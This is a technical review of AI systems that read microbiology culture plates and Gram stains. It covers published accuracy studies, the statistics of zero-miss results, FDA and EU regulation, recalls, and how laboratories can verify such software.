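The Alberta software was much less reliable at naming organisms. It labelled 134 plates as having heavy growth that was mainly or entirely *Enterococcus*, and the technologists disagreed with 100 of those labels. Most of these errors involved fine, light-blue growth that does not look like typical enterococci to a person. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Microbial Colony Analysis* also reports stronger evidence for sorting whole plates than for counting colonies directly.

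### Evaluations on screening swabs

Screening agar colours the colonies of interest and contains drugs that suppress most other bacteria, which makes the software's task easier. In *Comparison of an Automated Plate Assessment System (APAS Independence) and Artificial Intelligence*, Gammel, Ross and colleagues (2021) ran 5,913 plates from nose swabs through APAS at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore before a technologist read them. APAS flagged all 236 plates that the technologists called positive, and 152 others. The technologists had missed MRSA on five of the 152, each of which had only one or two colonies near the edge of the plate.

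The other 147 plates were false alarms. On 85, the swab had left a pink smear of mucus. Another 44 had colonies of other bacteria in a similar colour, and 18 had cracks or other defects in the agar.

Gammel and colleagues also tried the same software on agar for ordinary *S. aureus*, which it was not designed to read. This agar is identical to the one the software was designed for except that it lacks one antibiotic, which lets more harmless bacteria grow. APAS missed five of 143 positive plates, each with a single colony among heavier growth. Its sensitivity was 96.5%, compared with 100% on the original agar.

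In the larger Geneva MRSA study, technologists and PhenoMATRIX read the same plates from 17,223 swabs, and the software missed two of the 868 positives. Both plates had a few small, pale colonies, which the technologists noticed and PCR confirmed as MRSA. The software also flagged 146 swabs without MRSA. The hospital then ran PLUS on another 1,409 swabs. PLUS missed none of the 45 positives and released 1,297 negatives, all of which staff checked.

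Other results are similar but not always as good. The Geneva team cites an earlier study of 57,690 swabs in which PhenoMATRIX found every positive plate that people had found and 153 more. A later review, *Evolving microbiology laboratories* (Cherkaoui, Renzi and colleagues, 2026), cites a sensitivity of 98.2% for BD's MRSA reader at three North American sites. *PhenoMATRIX™ for the screening of Group B Streptococcus (GBS) carriage* reports that, on swabs from pregnant women, the software missed none of 108 positive plates and raised 71 false alarms.

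Cherkaoui, Renzi and colleagues in Geneva next tested PLUS on rectal swabs, which hospitals use to find carriers of several kinds of resistant gut bacteria (*Evaluation of PhenoMATRIX® PLUS for the culture-based rectal screening*, 2025). They cultured each swab on five plates, four of them selective. They chose a cautious rule under which the software ignored colony colour and checked only whether bacteria had grown on the selective agar. Technologists read the same images without knowing the software's results.

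| PLUS's decision | Technologists: no growth or negative | Technologists: needs further work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth or negative | 2,158 | 0 | 2,158 |
| Send to a person | 594 | 1,765 | 2,359 |
| Total | 2,752 | 1,765 | 4,517 |

PLUS could therefore handle 48% of the specimens with no human involvement, and it missed nothing that the technologists had found. It also made 594 unnecessary referrals, mostly for yeasts, harmless bacteria or traces of the sample that it misclassified as growth. The cautious rule is reasonable because an unnecessary referral only requires a technologist to look at some images, while a miss could leave a carrier in a shared room.

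### What zero misses can establish

A study with no misses does not show that the software never misses. It shows that the miss rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of positive specimens. Suppose the software misses each positive specimen with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it misses none of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

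(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the rectal swabs, *n* is 1,765 and the limit is 3/1,765, or about 0.17%, which is roughly one missed specimen in every 590 that need further work. At that rate, about three of the 2,158 negatives would have been wrong. *n* should not include all 4,517 specimens, because the software cannot miss anything in a truly negative specimen.

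The table shows the formula's results for the screening studies. With two misses instead of none, as in the first Geneva study, the same reasoning gives about 6.3/*n*.

| Study | Positives | Missed | Upper limit for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, rectal swabs | 1,765 | 0 | 0.17% |
| Geneva, MRSA, PhenoMATRIX | 868 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Johns Hopkins, MRSA, APAS | 241 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Group B streptococcus plates | 108 | 0 | 2.8% |
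| Geneva, MRSA, PLUS | 45 | 0 | 6.7% |

The first Geneva study recorded two misses, but it gives a tighter limit on the miss rate than three of the studies that recorded none. It is therefore better evidence about MRSA than the perfect score of PLUS on 45 positives.

The limit of 0.17% is an average over whatever the 1,765 specimens contained, so it says little about rare species. The Geneva team reports its results by plate and by specimen, but not by organism. If only ten of the specimens had held *Acinetobacter*, the software could miss a quarter of all *Acinetobacter* carriers and still have had a 5% chance of missing none of those ten. (The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for such a small number, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

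The 1,765 specimens also include some from non-carriers. They are the ones on which technologists would have done further work, and some would have turned out to hold nothing important. The upper limit on the share of true carriers that the software misses is therefore higher than 0.17%, though the published figures do not show by how much.

The limit also does not cover errors that the software shares with people. The technologists' reading of the same images was the reference standard, and an independent reader reviewed only the disagreements. Suppose 18 further specimens had colonies so faint that neither the technologists nor the software noticed them. The study would still have recorded no misses, but the true miss rate would have been 18 out of 1,783, or 1%, which is six times the calculated limit. At Johns Hopkins, people overlooked colonies on five of the 241 screening plates that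 had MRSA. Testing some of the agreed negatives by another method, such as PCR, would show whether the software also misses colonies that people overlook.

### Faster results in Halifax and Brampton

A hospital laboratory in Halifax, Canada, now releases negative urine cultures automatically. Before this began, Davidson, Porter and colleagues compared the PhenoMATRIX software with technologists on 2,972 urine samples (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) for use with Identifying Urine Culture Results*, 2024). The software classified 1,701 samples as no growth, no significant growth or *E. coli*, three categories the team was considering for automatic release. It disagreed with the technologists on eight of these, not counting swaps between the first two categories. In one of the eight, it reported no growth on a plate that had yeast. That is at least 0.06% of the software's negative results, which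 numbered at most 1,701.

The poster concludes that the laboratory could release all three categories. Halifax later used a narrower rule that covered only cultures with no growth or with fewer than ten colonies of normal genital bacteria.

*Improving turnaround times with artificial intelligence in microbiology* (Davidson, Heinstein and colleagues, 2026) reports how long urine results took at Halifax and at a much larger community laboratory in Brampton, Ontario. Its authors include Copan staff. The table gives the share of Halifax cultures that had a final report by each time.

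| Time since the sample arrived | Before PhenoMATRIX (June 2023) | PhenoMATRIX, staff release results (September 2024) | PLUS, automatic release (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 8.3% | 7.3% | 24.9% |
| 18 hours | 33.0% | 22.2% | 49.6% |
| 24 hours | 70.3% | 70.2% | 75.9% |

Sorting the images did not speed up the reports by itself, because someone still had to release the results. With automatic release, the average result came about 1.3 hours earlier than in 2023. That average includes positive cultures, which still need a person. If the whole gain came from the 58% of cultures that were negative, those results came about 2.3 hours earlier.

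The comparison covers three separate months over two years, so other changes may have contributed. For example, cultures with mixed growth, which a person has to sort out, fell from 21% to 17% of the total.

Brampton improved more, by about 5.3 hours, without automatic release. It also began reading urine cultures during the day instead of only in the evening, and Davidson and colleagues attribute much of the gain to that change. A laboratory that reads plates only on some shifts may therefore gain more from changing its timetable than from letting software release results.

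Both laboratories also moved a full-time technologist from urine cultures to other work. The study did not measure whether doctors acted on the earlier results, or how many of the automatically released negatives were wrong.

### When a released negative is wrong

Small error rates can affect many people. Halifax processes more than 65,000 urine samples a year, about 38,000 of which (58%) are negative. If 0.1% of those negative results were wrong, the laboratory would miss an infection or other significant growth in about 38 patients a year. The 0.1% is hypothetical, but it is not far from the rate implied by the one known error in the 2024 comparison. Most of these patients would probably suffer little harm, since doctors often treat urinary symptoms without waiting for the culture.

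The laboratory would be unlikely to find out about wrong negatives. When software wrongly flags a plate, a technologist looks at it and corrects the mistake, so the laboratory can count its false alarms every day. After a wrong negative, nobody picks a colony or runs a confirming test, and in Geneva the plate is discarded within an hour. A stored image helps only if someone has a reason to open it, and even then it may not settle the question. The Alberta team had images of its nine doubtful cultures but could not establish what had grown.

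Laboratories also throw away plates that people misread as negative. In the trials that Glasson and colleagues described, nearly 2% of microbiologists' decisions on urine cultures were to call a culture negative when two colleagues had called it positive. Software that wrongly released 0.1% of negatives might well miss fewer infections than the people it replaced.

One technologist may overlook a pale colony that another would notice, but a fixed program tends to miss the same kind of colony every time. A change in the laboratory can also affect every plate at once. DeYoung and colleagues list the manufacturer of the agar, and even the type and position of the barcode labels, among the details that have to stay the same. If a new batch of agar made colonies paler, a technologist would probably adjust or complain, but software that releases results automatically could go on reporting negatives.

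The safeguard usually cited against missed infections is that a doctor can order another culture if the patient's symptoms persist. This works well for an otherwise healthy adult with a bladder infection, who can return to the doctor within days. It is less reliable for a patient who cannot describe symptoms, and it fails for pregnant women who have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. Pregnant women are one of the few groups doctors treat for such bacteria.

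This safeguard also fails for screening, because carriers usually feel well. Some hospitals guard against missed carriers by screening repeatedly. Johns Hopkins, for example, screens intensive-care patients on admission and every week afterwards, so a missed carrier may be detected later if the stay is long enough.

A second culture is also a weaker check if the same software reads it. A new sample may well correct the mistake if the first plate was negative because the loop happened to pick up few bacteria, but the software may miss the organism again if it grows slowly or forms pale colonies, as with the Melbourne streptococci and the two MRSA plates in Geneva. Two negative results would then give the doctor more reason to believe that an infected patient is not infected.

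## What regulators require and what their records show

The FDA has authorised several programs that read culture plates, but apparently none that reads Gram stains or skin scrapings. Its files describe company studies in detail and state which of a program's answers a person must check. The agency has accepted weaker results from software when a person reviews every image.

### The first authorised plate reader

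In October 2016, the FDA authorised APAS Compact, an earlier, hand-loaded version of the APAS Independence. The manufacturer, Clever Culture Systems, used the "de novo" route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices unlike any already on the US market. Innolitics' *APAS Compact with Urine Analysis Module* reproduces the FDA's decision memorandum, which describes a study of leftover urine samples from one US and two foreign sites.

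Staff spread each sample on blood agar, which supports most urinary bacteria, and on MacConkey agar, which favours Gram-negative rods. After 18 hours, the machine and a panel of three microbiologists read the plates. The microbiologists did not know one another's results or the machine's. The machine classified each plate as "negative", "review" or "positive", and both "review" and "positive" counted as detecting growth.

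The analysis covers 9,224 of the 10,100 samples. Most of the others were excluded because nobody read the plates within the set time, or because another test result, such as a white cell count, would have influenced the machine's output. Among plates with growth, the machine detected it on 99.0% of the blood agar plates and 99.5% of the MacConkey plates. The next table combines the results from the two plates for each sample.

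| Panel's count, bacteria per millilitre | Samples | Machine answered "negative" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 2,575 | 2,150 | 83.5% |
| About 1,000 | 2,145 | 59 | 2.8% |
| About 10,000 | 2,043 | 7 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 or more | 2,461 | 3 | 0.1% |

A laboratory could have discarded the plates of 2,219 samples (24% of the total) unread. Of these, 69 (3.1%) had growth, but only ten had about 10,000 bacteria per millilitre or more. The memorandum does not explain why the three worst misses all came from one foreign site, which had 436 samples at the highest level.

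The memorandum also contains small mistakes. It gives the false negative rate on MacConkey agar as 0% to 1.3%, depending on the colony count, but its figures for one site show 3 misses on 147 plates, or 2.0%. The range it gives for blood agar, 0% to 2.9%, matches the site figures.

### Why hospitals reported a lower sensitivity

Brenton's team in Melbourne found a sensitivity of 94.2% for the APAS Independence, compared with 99.0% in the FDA file. Much of the gap comes from how the two studies defined success. In the FDA study the machine only had to detect some growth, while in Melbourne it had to report at least 10,000 bacteria per millilitre whenever the microbiologists did.

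The FDA file contains enough detail to apply both standards to the same plates. The panel found at least 10,000 bacteria per millilitre on 4,465 blood agar plates. The machine reported no growth on 11 of them, so it detected growth on 99.8%. On another 156, it detected growth but put the count below 10,000. The Melbourne standard counts both groups as misses, which gives a sensitivity of 96.3%. Differences in agar, patients and readers could account for the remaining two points.

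The 156 underestimates matter less than the 11 misses because a microbiologist would still examine the underestimated plates. A laboratory loses this protection if it releases low counts automatically, as Halifax does for fewer than ten colonies of normal genital bacteria.

The machine can flag a plate without finding every colony. In a separate test on blood agar that included very small colonies, it detected 238 of 391 *Pseudomonas* colonies (61%), and some of those it missed were more than 2 millimetres across. If each colony had an independent 61% chance of detection, the machine would miss 39% of plates with one colony but under 1% of plates with five. This helps explain why most misses in the clinical study were at the lowest colony counts.

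### Patients and plates outside the evidence

The study covered only uncomplicated urinary infections. According to the authorised instructions, the manufacturer has not evaluated the machine on urine from pregnant women or from people with weakened immune systems or known urinary tract disease, or on urine collected by invasive procedures. A missed infection can do more harm in several of these groups than in the patients studied.

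The laboratory must also use two specific agars from one supplier, Remel, and read the plates after 18 to 22 hours. Slow-growing bacteria may not be visible by then. When the company tested pure cultures of 16 species on blood agar, the machine flagged every plate of 14 species. It did not flag every plate of *Lactobacillus rhamnosus*, which is usually harmless, or *Aerococcus urinae*, which can cause urinary infections.

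### What the rules demand of companies and laboratories

With this authorisation, the FDA created a new device category, "automated image assessment system for microbial colonies on solid culture media", under regulation 21 CFR 866.2190. In its published order, the FDA (2017) placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Companies that want to sell such a system must meet these "special controls":

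1. Describe the technology, including the algorithms and any expert rules for judging and counting colonies.
2. Provide laboratory studies of the device's performance.
3. Provide clinical studies in the kind of patients the device is for, comparing it with an acceptable reference method under a statistical plan fixed in advance.
4. Document the software, including the thresholds that determine its results.
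5. Tell users how to run quality control.
6. Explain in the labelling how to interpret results, when a microbiologist must review plates, and how the device performed in the studies.
7. Test whether users can operate the device safely, and offer them training.

The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity, and many of its requirements apply only "as appropriate". To sell a later product, a company usually has to show, through a process called 510(k) clearance, that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

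Each product's authorised use determines what laboratory staff must do. For APAS, a microbiologist must review urine plates only if they show growth. The FDA relied on this review when it accepted other errors. In one test, the company mixed group B streptococci with ten times as many enterococci, and the machine recognised the streptococci in only 28 of 63 images. It still flagged every image as positive, so a microbiologist would have had a chance to find the streptococci.

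### Later clearances

The FDA cleared the APAS Independence for urine in May 2019. Innolitics' *APAS Independence with Urine Analysis Module* shows that the manufacturer compared the new machine with the old one on 350 leftover samples instead of repeating the large clinical study, because both machines used the same optics and software. Even if all 350 had contained bacteria and the new machine had missed none, its true miss rate could have been as high as 0.9%.

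In October 2021, the agency cleared APAS software for MRSA screening on two brands of agar. According to Innolitics, the clinical samples came from one Australian site, and the manufacturer added about 400 artificial MRSA-positive samples to cover strains from other countries. The software agreed with panels of Australian and US microbiologists on 99.2% to 100% of the plates they considered suspicious. The artificial samples may be easier to classify than swabs that grow only a few pale colonies, like the two that PhenoMATRIX missed in Geneva.

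On one of the agars, the Australian and US panels agreed on only 90.6% of suspicious plates. The company therefore added another possible result, "presumptive non-MRSA", to the software for that agar. A microbiologist must review plates marked "presumptive MRSA" or "presumptive non-MRSA". Plates marked "negative" need no review.

BD's competing MRSA program had weaker results. Innolitics' *BD Kiestra Methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) Application, BD Kiestra MRSA App* describes a study of 1,593 nose swabs from three sites. The program agreed with microbiologists on 98.2% of plates with mauve colonies, which suggest MRSA, but on only 75.6% of plates without growth. The FDA found this acceptable because a person must review every image.

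The same condition applies to PhenoMATRIX, which the FDA cleared in January 2026 for a much wider range of samples. The agency's file describes a test with 5,845 images at three US laboratories. Microbiologists agreed with the program's classification of 98.8%, 97.1% and 93.8% of samples at the three sites. They saw the program's suggestion before they confirmed or changed it, so independent readers might have disagreed more often.

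Each laboratory writes its own sorting rules for PhenoMATRIX, so the three figures also come from three different configurations. Copan argued that the program needs no quality control procedure of its own because a microbiologist checks every image. That reasoning would not apply to automatic release. Copan confirmed in a statement carried by the news agency AAP that laboratories outside the United States use automatic release.

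### Gram stain and skin classifiers

No program that classifies Gram stains or detects fungi in skin scrapings appears to have FDA clearance. Techcyte's *Fusion Bacteriology Suite* page describes a program that classifies bacteria and yeasts on Gram-stained slides and is limited to research use in the United States. Techcyte's *Press + Events* page lists a UK registration for the company's Gram stain and acid-fast software in September 2025. The EU mark that Techcyte announced in March 2026 is for its pathology platform, Fusion AP, and is not evidence that the Gram stain program has one.

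Japanese hospitals already use GramEye's Mycrium, a machine that automates Gram staining and uses AI to analyse the slides. GramEye led a project on the machine with funding from AMED, Japan's medical research agency. The project summary, *AI搭載グラム染色自動解析装置（Mycrium®）の多施設導入による業務効率化・タスクシフト研究* (2026), reports that Mycrium cut the time staff had to spend on Gram staining by about 90%, and presents the machine as a substitute for staff at night and on holidays. Mycrium is in class I, Japan's lowest risk class, where manufacturers must notify the regulator but don't need its approval. The classification is therefore not evidence that the machine reads slides accurately. A company announcement, *GramEye Raises 570 Million Yen in Series B Funding*, lists FDA approval among GramEye's goals.

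A US hospital that builds its own classifier may not need FDA clearance. In May 2024, the FDA adopted a rule to oversee laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and uses itself, in the same way as commercial tests. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, and the FDA withdrew it that September. Laboratory-developed tests remain subject to laboratory accreditation rules. How far the ruling applies to an image classifier is less clear, because the FDA has long treated some diagnostic software as a device in its own right.

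### European rules

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation has applied since May 2022. Under the directive it replaced, most manufacturers of diagnostic tests certified their own products, so an older EU mark may not mean that anyone outside the company examined the evidence. The regulation has four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest), and requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess products in classes B to D. A program that detects bacteria in blood samples would probably be in class C.

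Older self-certified products can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if they are class C, or the end of 2029 if they are class B, under a 2024 amendment that extended the transitional period. The manufacturer must meet interim deadlines and must not significantly change the product's design or purpose. A new Gram stain classifier does not qualify for the extension, and an old one could lose it if the manufacturer substantially redesigns the product.

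The EU's AI Act treats AI products that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk. Their manufacturers must also manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable and representative data, keep logs, and design the product so that people can oversee it. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to medical products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. Laboratories buying software in December 2026 therefore cannot assume that it already meets these requirements.

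### Changing a cleared program

A manufacturer can retrain a neural network on new images in a few days, but the retrained network may make different mistakes. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new clearance. The manufacturer initially decides whether a change meets that threshold.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks and benefits of the changes. For a plate reader, such a plan could allow retraining for a new brand of agar if the new version missed no more positive plates than the old one on a fixed set of images. A change outside the plan may still need a new clearance.

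According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) entry for PhenoMATRIX, the agency did not authorise such a plan for that program. Other microbiology products have one. For example, *K251875 LifeScale Gram Negative Kit (LSGN) with the LifeScale AST system* lists a plan for a test that measures antibiotic resistance in positive blood cultures. The FDA cleared the test in October 2025.

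These rules apply to changes the manufacturer makes. The cleared use allows a laboratory to rewrite its own PhenoMATRIX sorting rules. If a laboratory raised the colony limit for its "no significant growth" folder from 10 to 100, more plates from patients with real infections could be sorted into it, even though the software had not changed.

In a separate draft guidance from January 2025 on AI device software more generally, the FDA recommends that companies describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant subgroups, and plan how to monitor the product after release. FDA guidance is advice, and companies can meet the legal requirements in other ways.

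### Recalls

In the United States, a "recall" can be a correction, such as a software update, so a recalled product may stay in the laboratory. The three recalls in the table are all class II, meaning the product could cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm.

| Recall began | Product | Problem | US units |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | BD Kiestra Urine Culture Application | Colony count from the image might not match the plate | 23 |
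| May 2025 | PhenoMATRIX | On the market without FDA clearance | 14 |
| June 2026 | WASPLab user interface | Software's suggestion could replace the user's result | 1 |

The FDA's recall notice, *Class 2 Device Recall BD Kiestra Urine Culture Application* (2024), warns that wrong counts could affect diagnosis and care. BD told users to check the automated counts and images against the actual plates. That check takes up much of the time users save by reading images on a screen. The notice does not report how many counts were wrong or whether any patient was harmed.

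The PhenoMATRIX recall was over missing FDA authorisation, not a known defect. The California Department of Public Health's *California Device Recall Information Sheet* (2025) gives this reason and adds that colony counts or descriptions might therefore be inaccurate. The recall began on 6 May 2025, according to RegDataLab's *Z-1812-2025 Class II Ongoing* (2025). The FDA received Copan's application ten days later and cleared the program the following January.

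The WASPLab fault is the most worrying of the three because it could undo human review. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall WASPLab* (2026) notice, when a user changed the result that PhenoMATRIX suggested, WASPLab could under certain conditions still send the original suggestion to the laboratory's computer system. Copan released a corrected version and told laboratories to check any results they had changed. Only one US unit was affected, but Health Canada also issued a notice about the fault.

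Faults in related equipment can also delay a result without causing a misreading. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BD Kiestra* (2026) notice describes a fault in BD's ReadA incubator that could make parts of the system unreachable by remote connection after a reboot, which could delay retrieving plates.

### Why few reports do not mean few errors

Recall records are easy to miss because the FDA files these products under different categories. RegDataLab's *PPU — Microbial Colony Image Assessment System Class II* page lists only the two APAS urine readers and PhenoMATRIX in the category created in 2016. The FDA filed the BD urine program under "automated colony counter", WASPLab under data processing modules and ReadA under incubators, so a search for recalls in the 2016 category alone would miss all three.

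A recall record also exists only if a company starts a correction or removal, which usually requires someone to notice a problem. In an October 2021 summary of its application for the MRSA software, Clever Culture Systems said that the APAS urine reader had never had a design-related recall. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a laboratory that discards plates classified as negative without anyone reading them rarely finds out that a classification was wrong.

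The FDA collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions in an adverse-event database, but warns that the number of reports cannot show how often a device fails. Many events go unreported, and the database does not record how many samples each device processed.

Suppose that software wrongly releases 38 negative urine cultures a year, as in the earlier Halifax example. If a later culture reveals one in ten of these errors, the laboratory traces one in five of those to the software, and someone reports one in four of the traced errors, the expected number of reports is

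38 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.19 a year,

or about one report every five years. These proportions are invented, but the product stays small unless laboratories detect and report most errors.

Some misses may never count as malfunctions. The FDA authorised APAS Compact knowing that it had missed growth in 69 of 6,649 samples, so a laboratory that later found a similar miss might reasonably conclude that the machine was working as described. Such an error would lead to a recall only if someone noticed that misses had become more frequent than in the original study, which would require a laboratory to recheck some of its negative plates.

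## What a laboratory should check before and after relying on the software

US law requires each laboratory to test a new system itself before reporting any patient's result from it, because FDA clearance does not show that a program works with a particular hospital's stain, camera and patients. The law leaves most of the test's design to the laboratory's director. No official procedure seems to exist yet for testing software that reads Gram stains, so a laboratory has to assemble one from general rules, published advice and its own reasoning.

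### What the rules require

The main US rule is 42 CFR 493.1253, part of the federal laboratory regulations known as CLIA. The rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile's *Standard* page, requires a laboratory that introduces an unmodified, FDA-cleared system to show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range. Precision here means repeatability, or whether the same sample gives the same result twice. A fixed program gives the same result for the same image every time, so a useful test of repeatability has to start with a new smear.

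If the laboratory has modified the system, or if the system has no FDA clearance, the laboratory must establish the system's performance itself. This stricter requirement would apply to any Gram stain reader in the United States, since none appears to have clearance. It would probably also apply to a laboratory that let PhenoMATRIX release results automatically, because the FDA cleared that program only for use by staff who evaluate every image. The end of the rule, on FindLaw's *Standard* page, also requires the laboratory to base its control procedures on the performance it found and to document all of this work.

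ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, also requires verification before use. Its 2022 edition requires a laboratory that releases results automatically to validate the release criteria, check them again after relevant changes, and be able to suspend automatic release quickly. Laboratories must follow the standard if they hold or need accreditation under it.

*CAP Response to HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (College of American Pathologists, 2026) states that the checklists the College uses to accredit more than 8,300 laboratories require them to verify or validate new methods, including AI. But detailed guidance is scarce. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) found no formal guidelines for checking such systems. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that a College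 committee planned to submit a guide to a journal in 2026.

Laboratories have better guidance for checking plate readers. *Verification of Laboratory Automation in Microbiology* (Alby and Culbreath, 2025) recommends sample numbers and acceptance criteria for plate imaging and automated interpretation. It is a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit that writes laboratory standards. Its scope includes machines that prepare Gram smears but does not mention software that reads them. Steven Giglio, one of its authors, worked for the plate-reader company LBT Innovations in 2022.

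The table shows the status of each step for a US laboratory that the College accredits.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on local samples | Required | 42 CFR 493.1253 |
| Write down the permitted use and the worst error | Recommended | College checklist, in general terms |
| Set separate limits for each kind of error | Inferred | Unequal harm from different errors |
| Run the software silently beside routine reading | Inferred | Weaknesses of tests on stored images |
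| Detect badly prepared slides | Required | 42 CFR 493.1251 |
| Withhold "none" and "mixed" answers | Recommended | Japanese blood culture trial |
| Test the rules for automatic release | Recommended | CLSI; ISO 15189 requires it where it applies |
| Compare slide answers with culture | Required in general terms | 42 CFR 493.1281 |
| Re-read a random share of released negatives | Inferred | Nobody else would find these errors |
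| Test again after a change | Recommended | CLSI and the College |
| Have a fallback | Required | 42 CFR 493.1251 |
| Check that staff read microscopy consistently | Required | College checklist |

Legal requirements could change for companies that only analyse images. According to *Revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, the agency that runs CLIA proposed in July 2026 to treat certain stand-alone algorithms as services that do not need a regulated laboratory. The proposal concerns payment for digital pathology and would probably not affect a hospital laboratory that stains the slide and reports the result itself.

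### The permitted use and the worst error

Before any testing, the laboratory should write down what the software is allowed to do. For a blood slide reader, the record should include the brand of bottle, the stain, the camera, the classes the software can report and who sees its results first.

The College of American Pathologists' *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, a 2019 teaching case, shows why staff need to know which classes a program can report. A program for cervical biopsies labels a slide "benign reactive" although its cells suggest herpes. The program has no class for herpes, so this was the best available label. A pathologist who knew the list of classes would not take that label as evidence against an infection. Staff who use a blood slide reader also need to know whether it can report yeasts or Gram-negative cocci.

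The worst error on a blood slide is usually to report Gram-negative rods as Gram-positive or to miss them. On a urine plate whose result is released automatically, the worst error is to report heavy growth as negative. The College has begun to ask laboratories to look for such risks in advance, but the new checklist item is "phase zero", which means the College uses it only to collect data (Newitt, 2026, *2025 checklist*).

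Each kind of error needs its own limit, because a program can meet a limit on overall accuracy while failing on a rare class. A laboratory might accept a program that labels at most 1% of Gram-negative rods "Gram-positive" or "none", but tolerate 5% confusion between clusters and chains. The laboratory also needs to set a minimum share of slides that the program must classify, because a program could meet every other limit by referring most slides for manual review.

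### How many samples a laboratory needs

A laboratory that sees no misses among *n* positive samples can claim, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 3/*n*. By the exact calculation, it needs 299 positive samples with no misses to claim a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good programs. If the true miss rate is 0.25%, a quarter of the 1% limit, the chance of seeing no misses in 299 samples is

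(1 − 0.0025)²⁹⁹ ≈ 47%.

The program would fail more than half the time. With 628 samples, the laboratory could allow two misses and still claim a miss rate below 1%, and the same program would pass about 79% of the time.

These numbers apply to each class separately. The next table assumes a laboratory with 400 positive bottles a month and the rough mix of organisms used earlier to reweight the Japanese trial.

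| What the slide shows | Slides a month | Time to collect 299 | Time to collect 2,995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-positive cocci | 216 | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Gram-negative rods | 120 | 2.5 months | 2 years |
| Yeasts | 28 | 11 months | 9 years |
| Gram-positive rods | 20 | 15 months | 12 years |
| Mixed organisms | 8 | 3 years | 31 years |
| One species found in 1 of 1,000 bottles | 0.4 | 62 years | 620 years |

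The real times would be longer, because bottles from one patient usually hold the same strain and should not count as separate samples.

Actual verification studies are much smaller. According to the College's teaching case, neither the College nor CLIA sets a required number of cases, so the teaching case borrows a minimum of 60 from guidance on slide scanners. Sixty blood slides in the mix above would include about four yeasts. If the program recognised all four, its true miss rate for yeasts could still be as high as 53%. In a larger study described by Albert, pathologists in Galveston, Texas, tested a cancer detector on 318 of their own prostate slides. The detector gave none of the 104 cancers a low probability, so its true miss rate could be as high as 2.8%.

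A small local study can still detect a large failure. If a hospital's stain raised the miss rate for Gram-negative rods to 10%, a set of 30 such slides would include at least one miss 96% of the time. So a laboratory can reasonably rely on the developer's larger studies for the exact miss rate in common organisms, and use its own slides to check that local conditions don't cause the program to fail.

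For rare organisms, hospitals have to pool their slides. Fifty hospitals that each contributed six slides of one species would have 300. But if the program missed all six slides from one hospital because of the stain that hospital used, and none from the others, the overall miss rate would be only 2%. Pooled results should therefore report each hospital's miss rate separately.

### Spiked samples

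Alternatively, a laboratory can spike a bottle by adding a known strain to it. Furui Ebisawa and colleagues' two large hospitals had 1,112 positive sets of blood cultures in four months. The researchers needed only three slides per category from each hospital, but they still had to add 78 spiked samples.

The team acknowledges that bacteria grown in a patient's tissue may look different from bacteria grown in a bottle. Spiked samples also lack the effects of a patient's antibiotics, which can make rod-shaped bacteria grow into threads. Many bottles spiked with the same strain are closer to one independent sample than to many. The urine app scored perfectly on Gram-negative cocci in Kobe, but on only three samples, and it did not repeat that score in Tokyo.

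A laboratory can reduce these problems by using several strains from past patients and letting the instrument flag the bottles in the usual way. It should report results for spiked and patient samples separately. Failure on spiked samples is good evidence of a weakness, but success is only weak evidence that the program will recognise the organism in a patient's blood.

### Running the software silently

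In a silent run, the software processes every new slide and stores its answer, but neither the technician nor the doctor sees it. The laboratory later compares both the software's answers and the technicians' answers with the culture results.

A silent run, in which the software reads incoming samples but its results don't affect patient care, tests conditions that stored slides leave out, such as hurried smears made at night and bottles containing organisms the program has no class for. The College's teaching case advises that a validation study imitate the real clinical environment, and a silent run comes closest to this without exposing patients to the software's errors. It also provides the missing measurement of how often software and people misread the same slides.

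In the laboratory above, three months of silent running would give about 360 slides of Gram-negative rods, enough to test a 1% limit. It would give only about 24 mixed slides, so even if the software missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be 12%. During those months, the laboratory would pay for the scanning without getting results any faster.

### Checking the slide before the software reads it

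US law already requires a laboratory's procedure manual to cover the detection of badly prepared slides (eCFR). A person reading slides notices bad ones without much thought, but software needs a separate check that rejects them before the classifier gives a confident answer.

Hata, Reed and Magee (2023), in *A Novel Quality Control Solution for Gram Stain*, tested an automated image quality check at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. Two microbiologists chose 29 slides from positive blood cultures. Some were good, and others had too much or too little decolourising, thick smears or specks of stain. The team took 197 images and judged 81 to be suboptimal. One network sorted the images by background colour, from pale to indigo, and a second then classed them as acceptable or suboptimal. The system made no mistakes on 92 test images.

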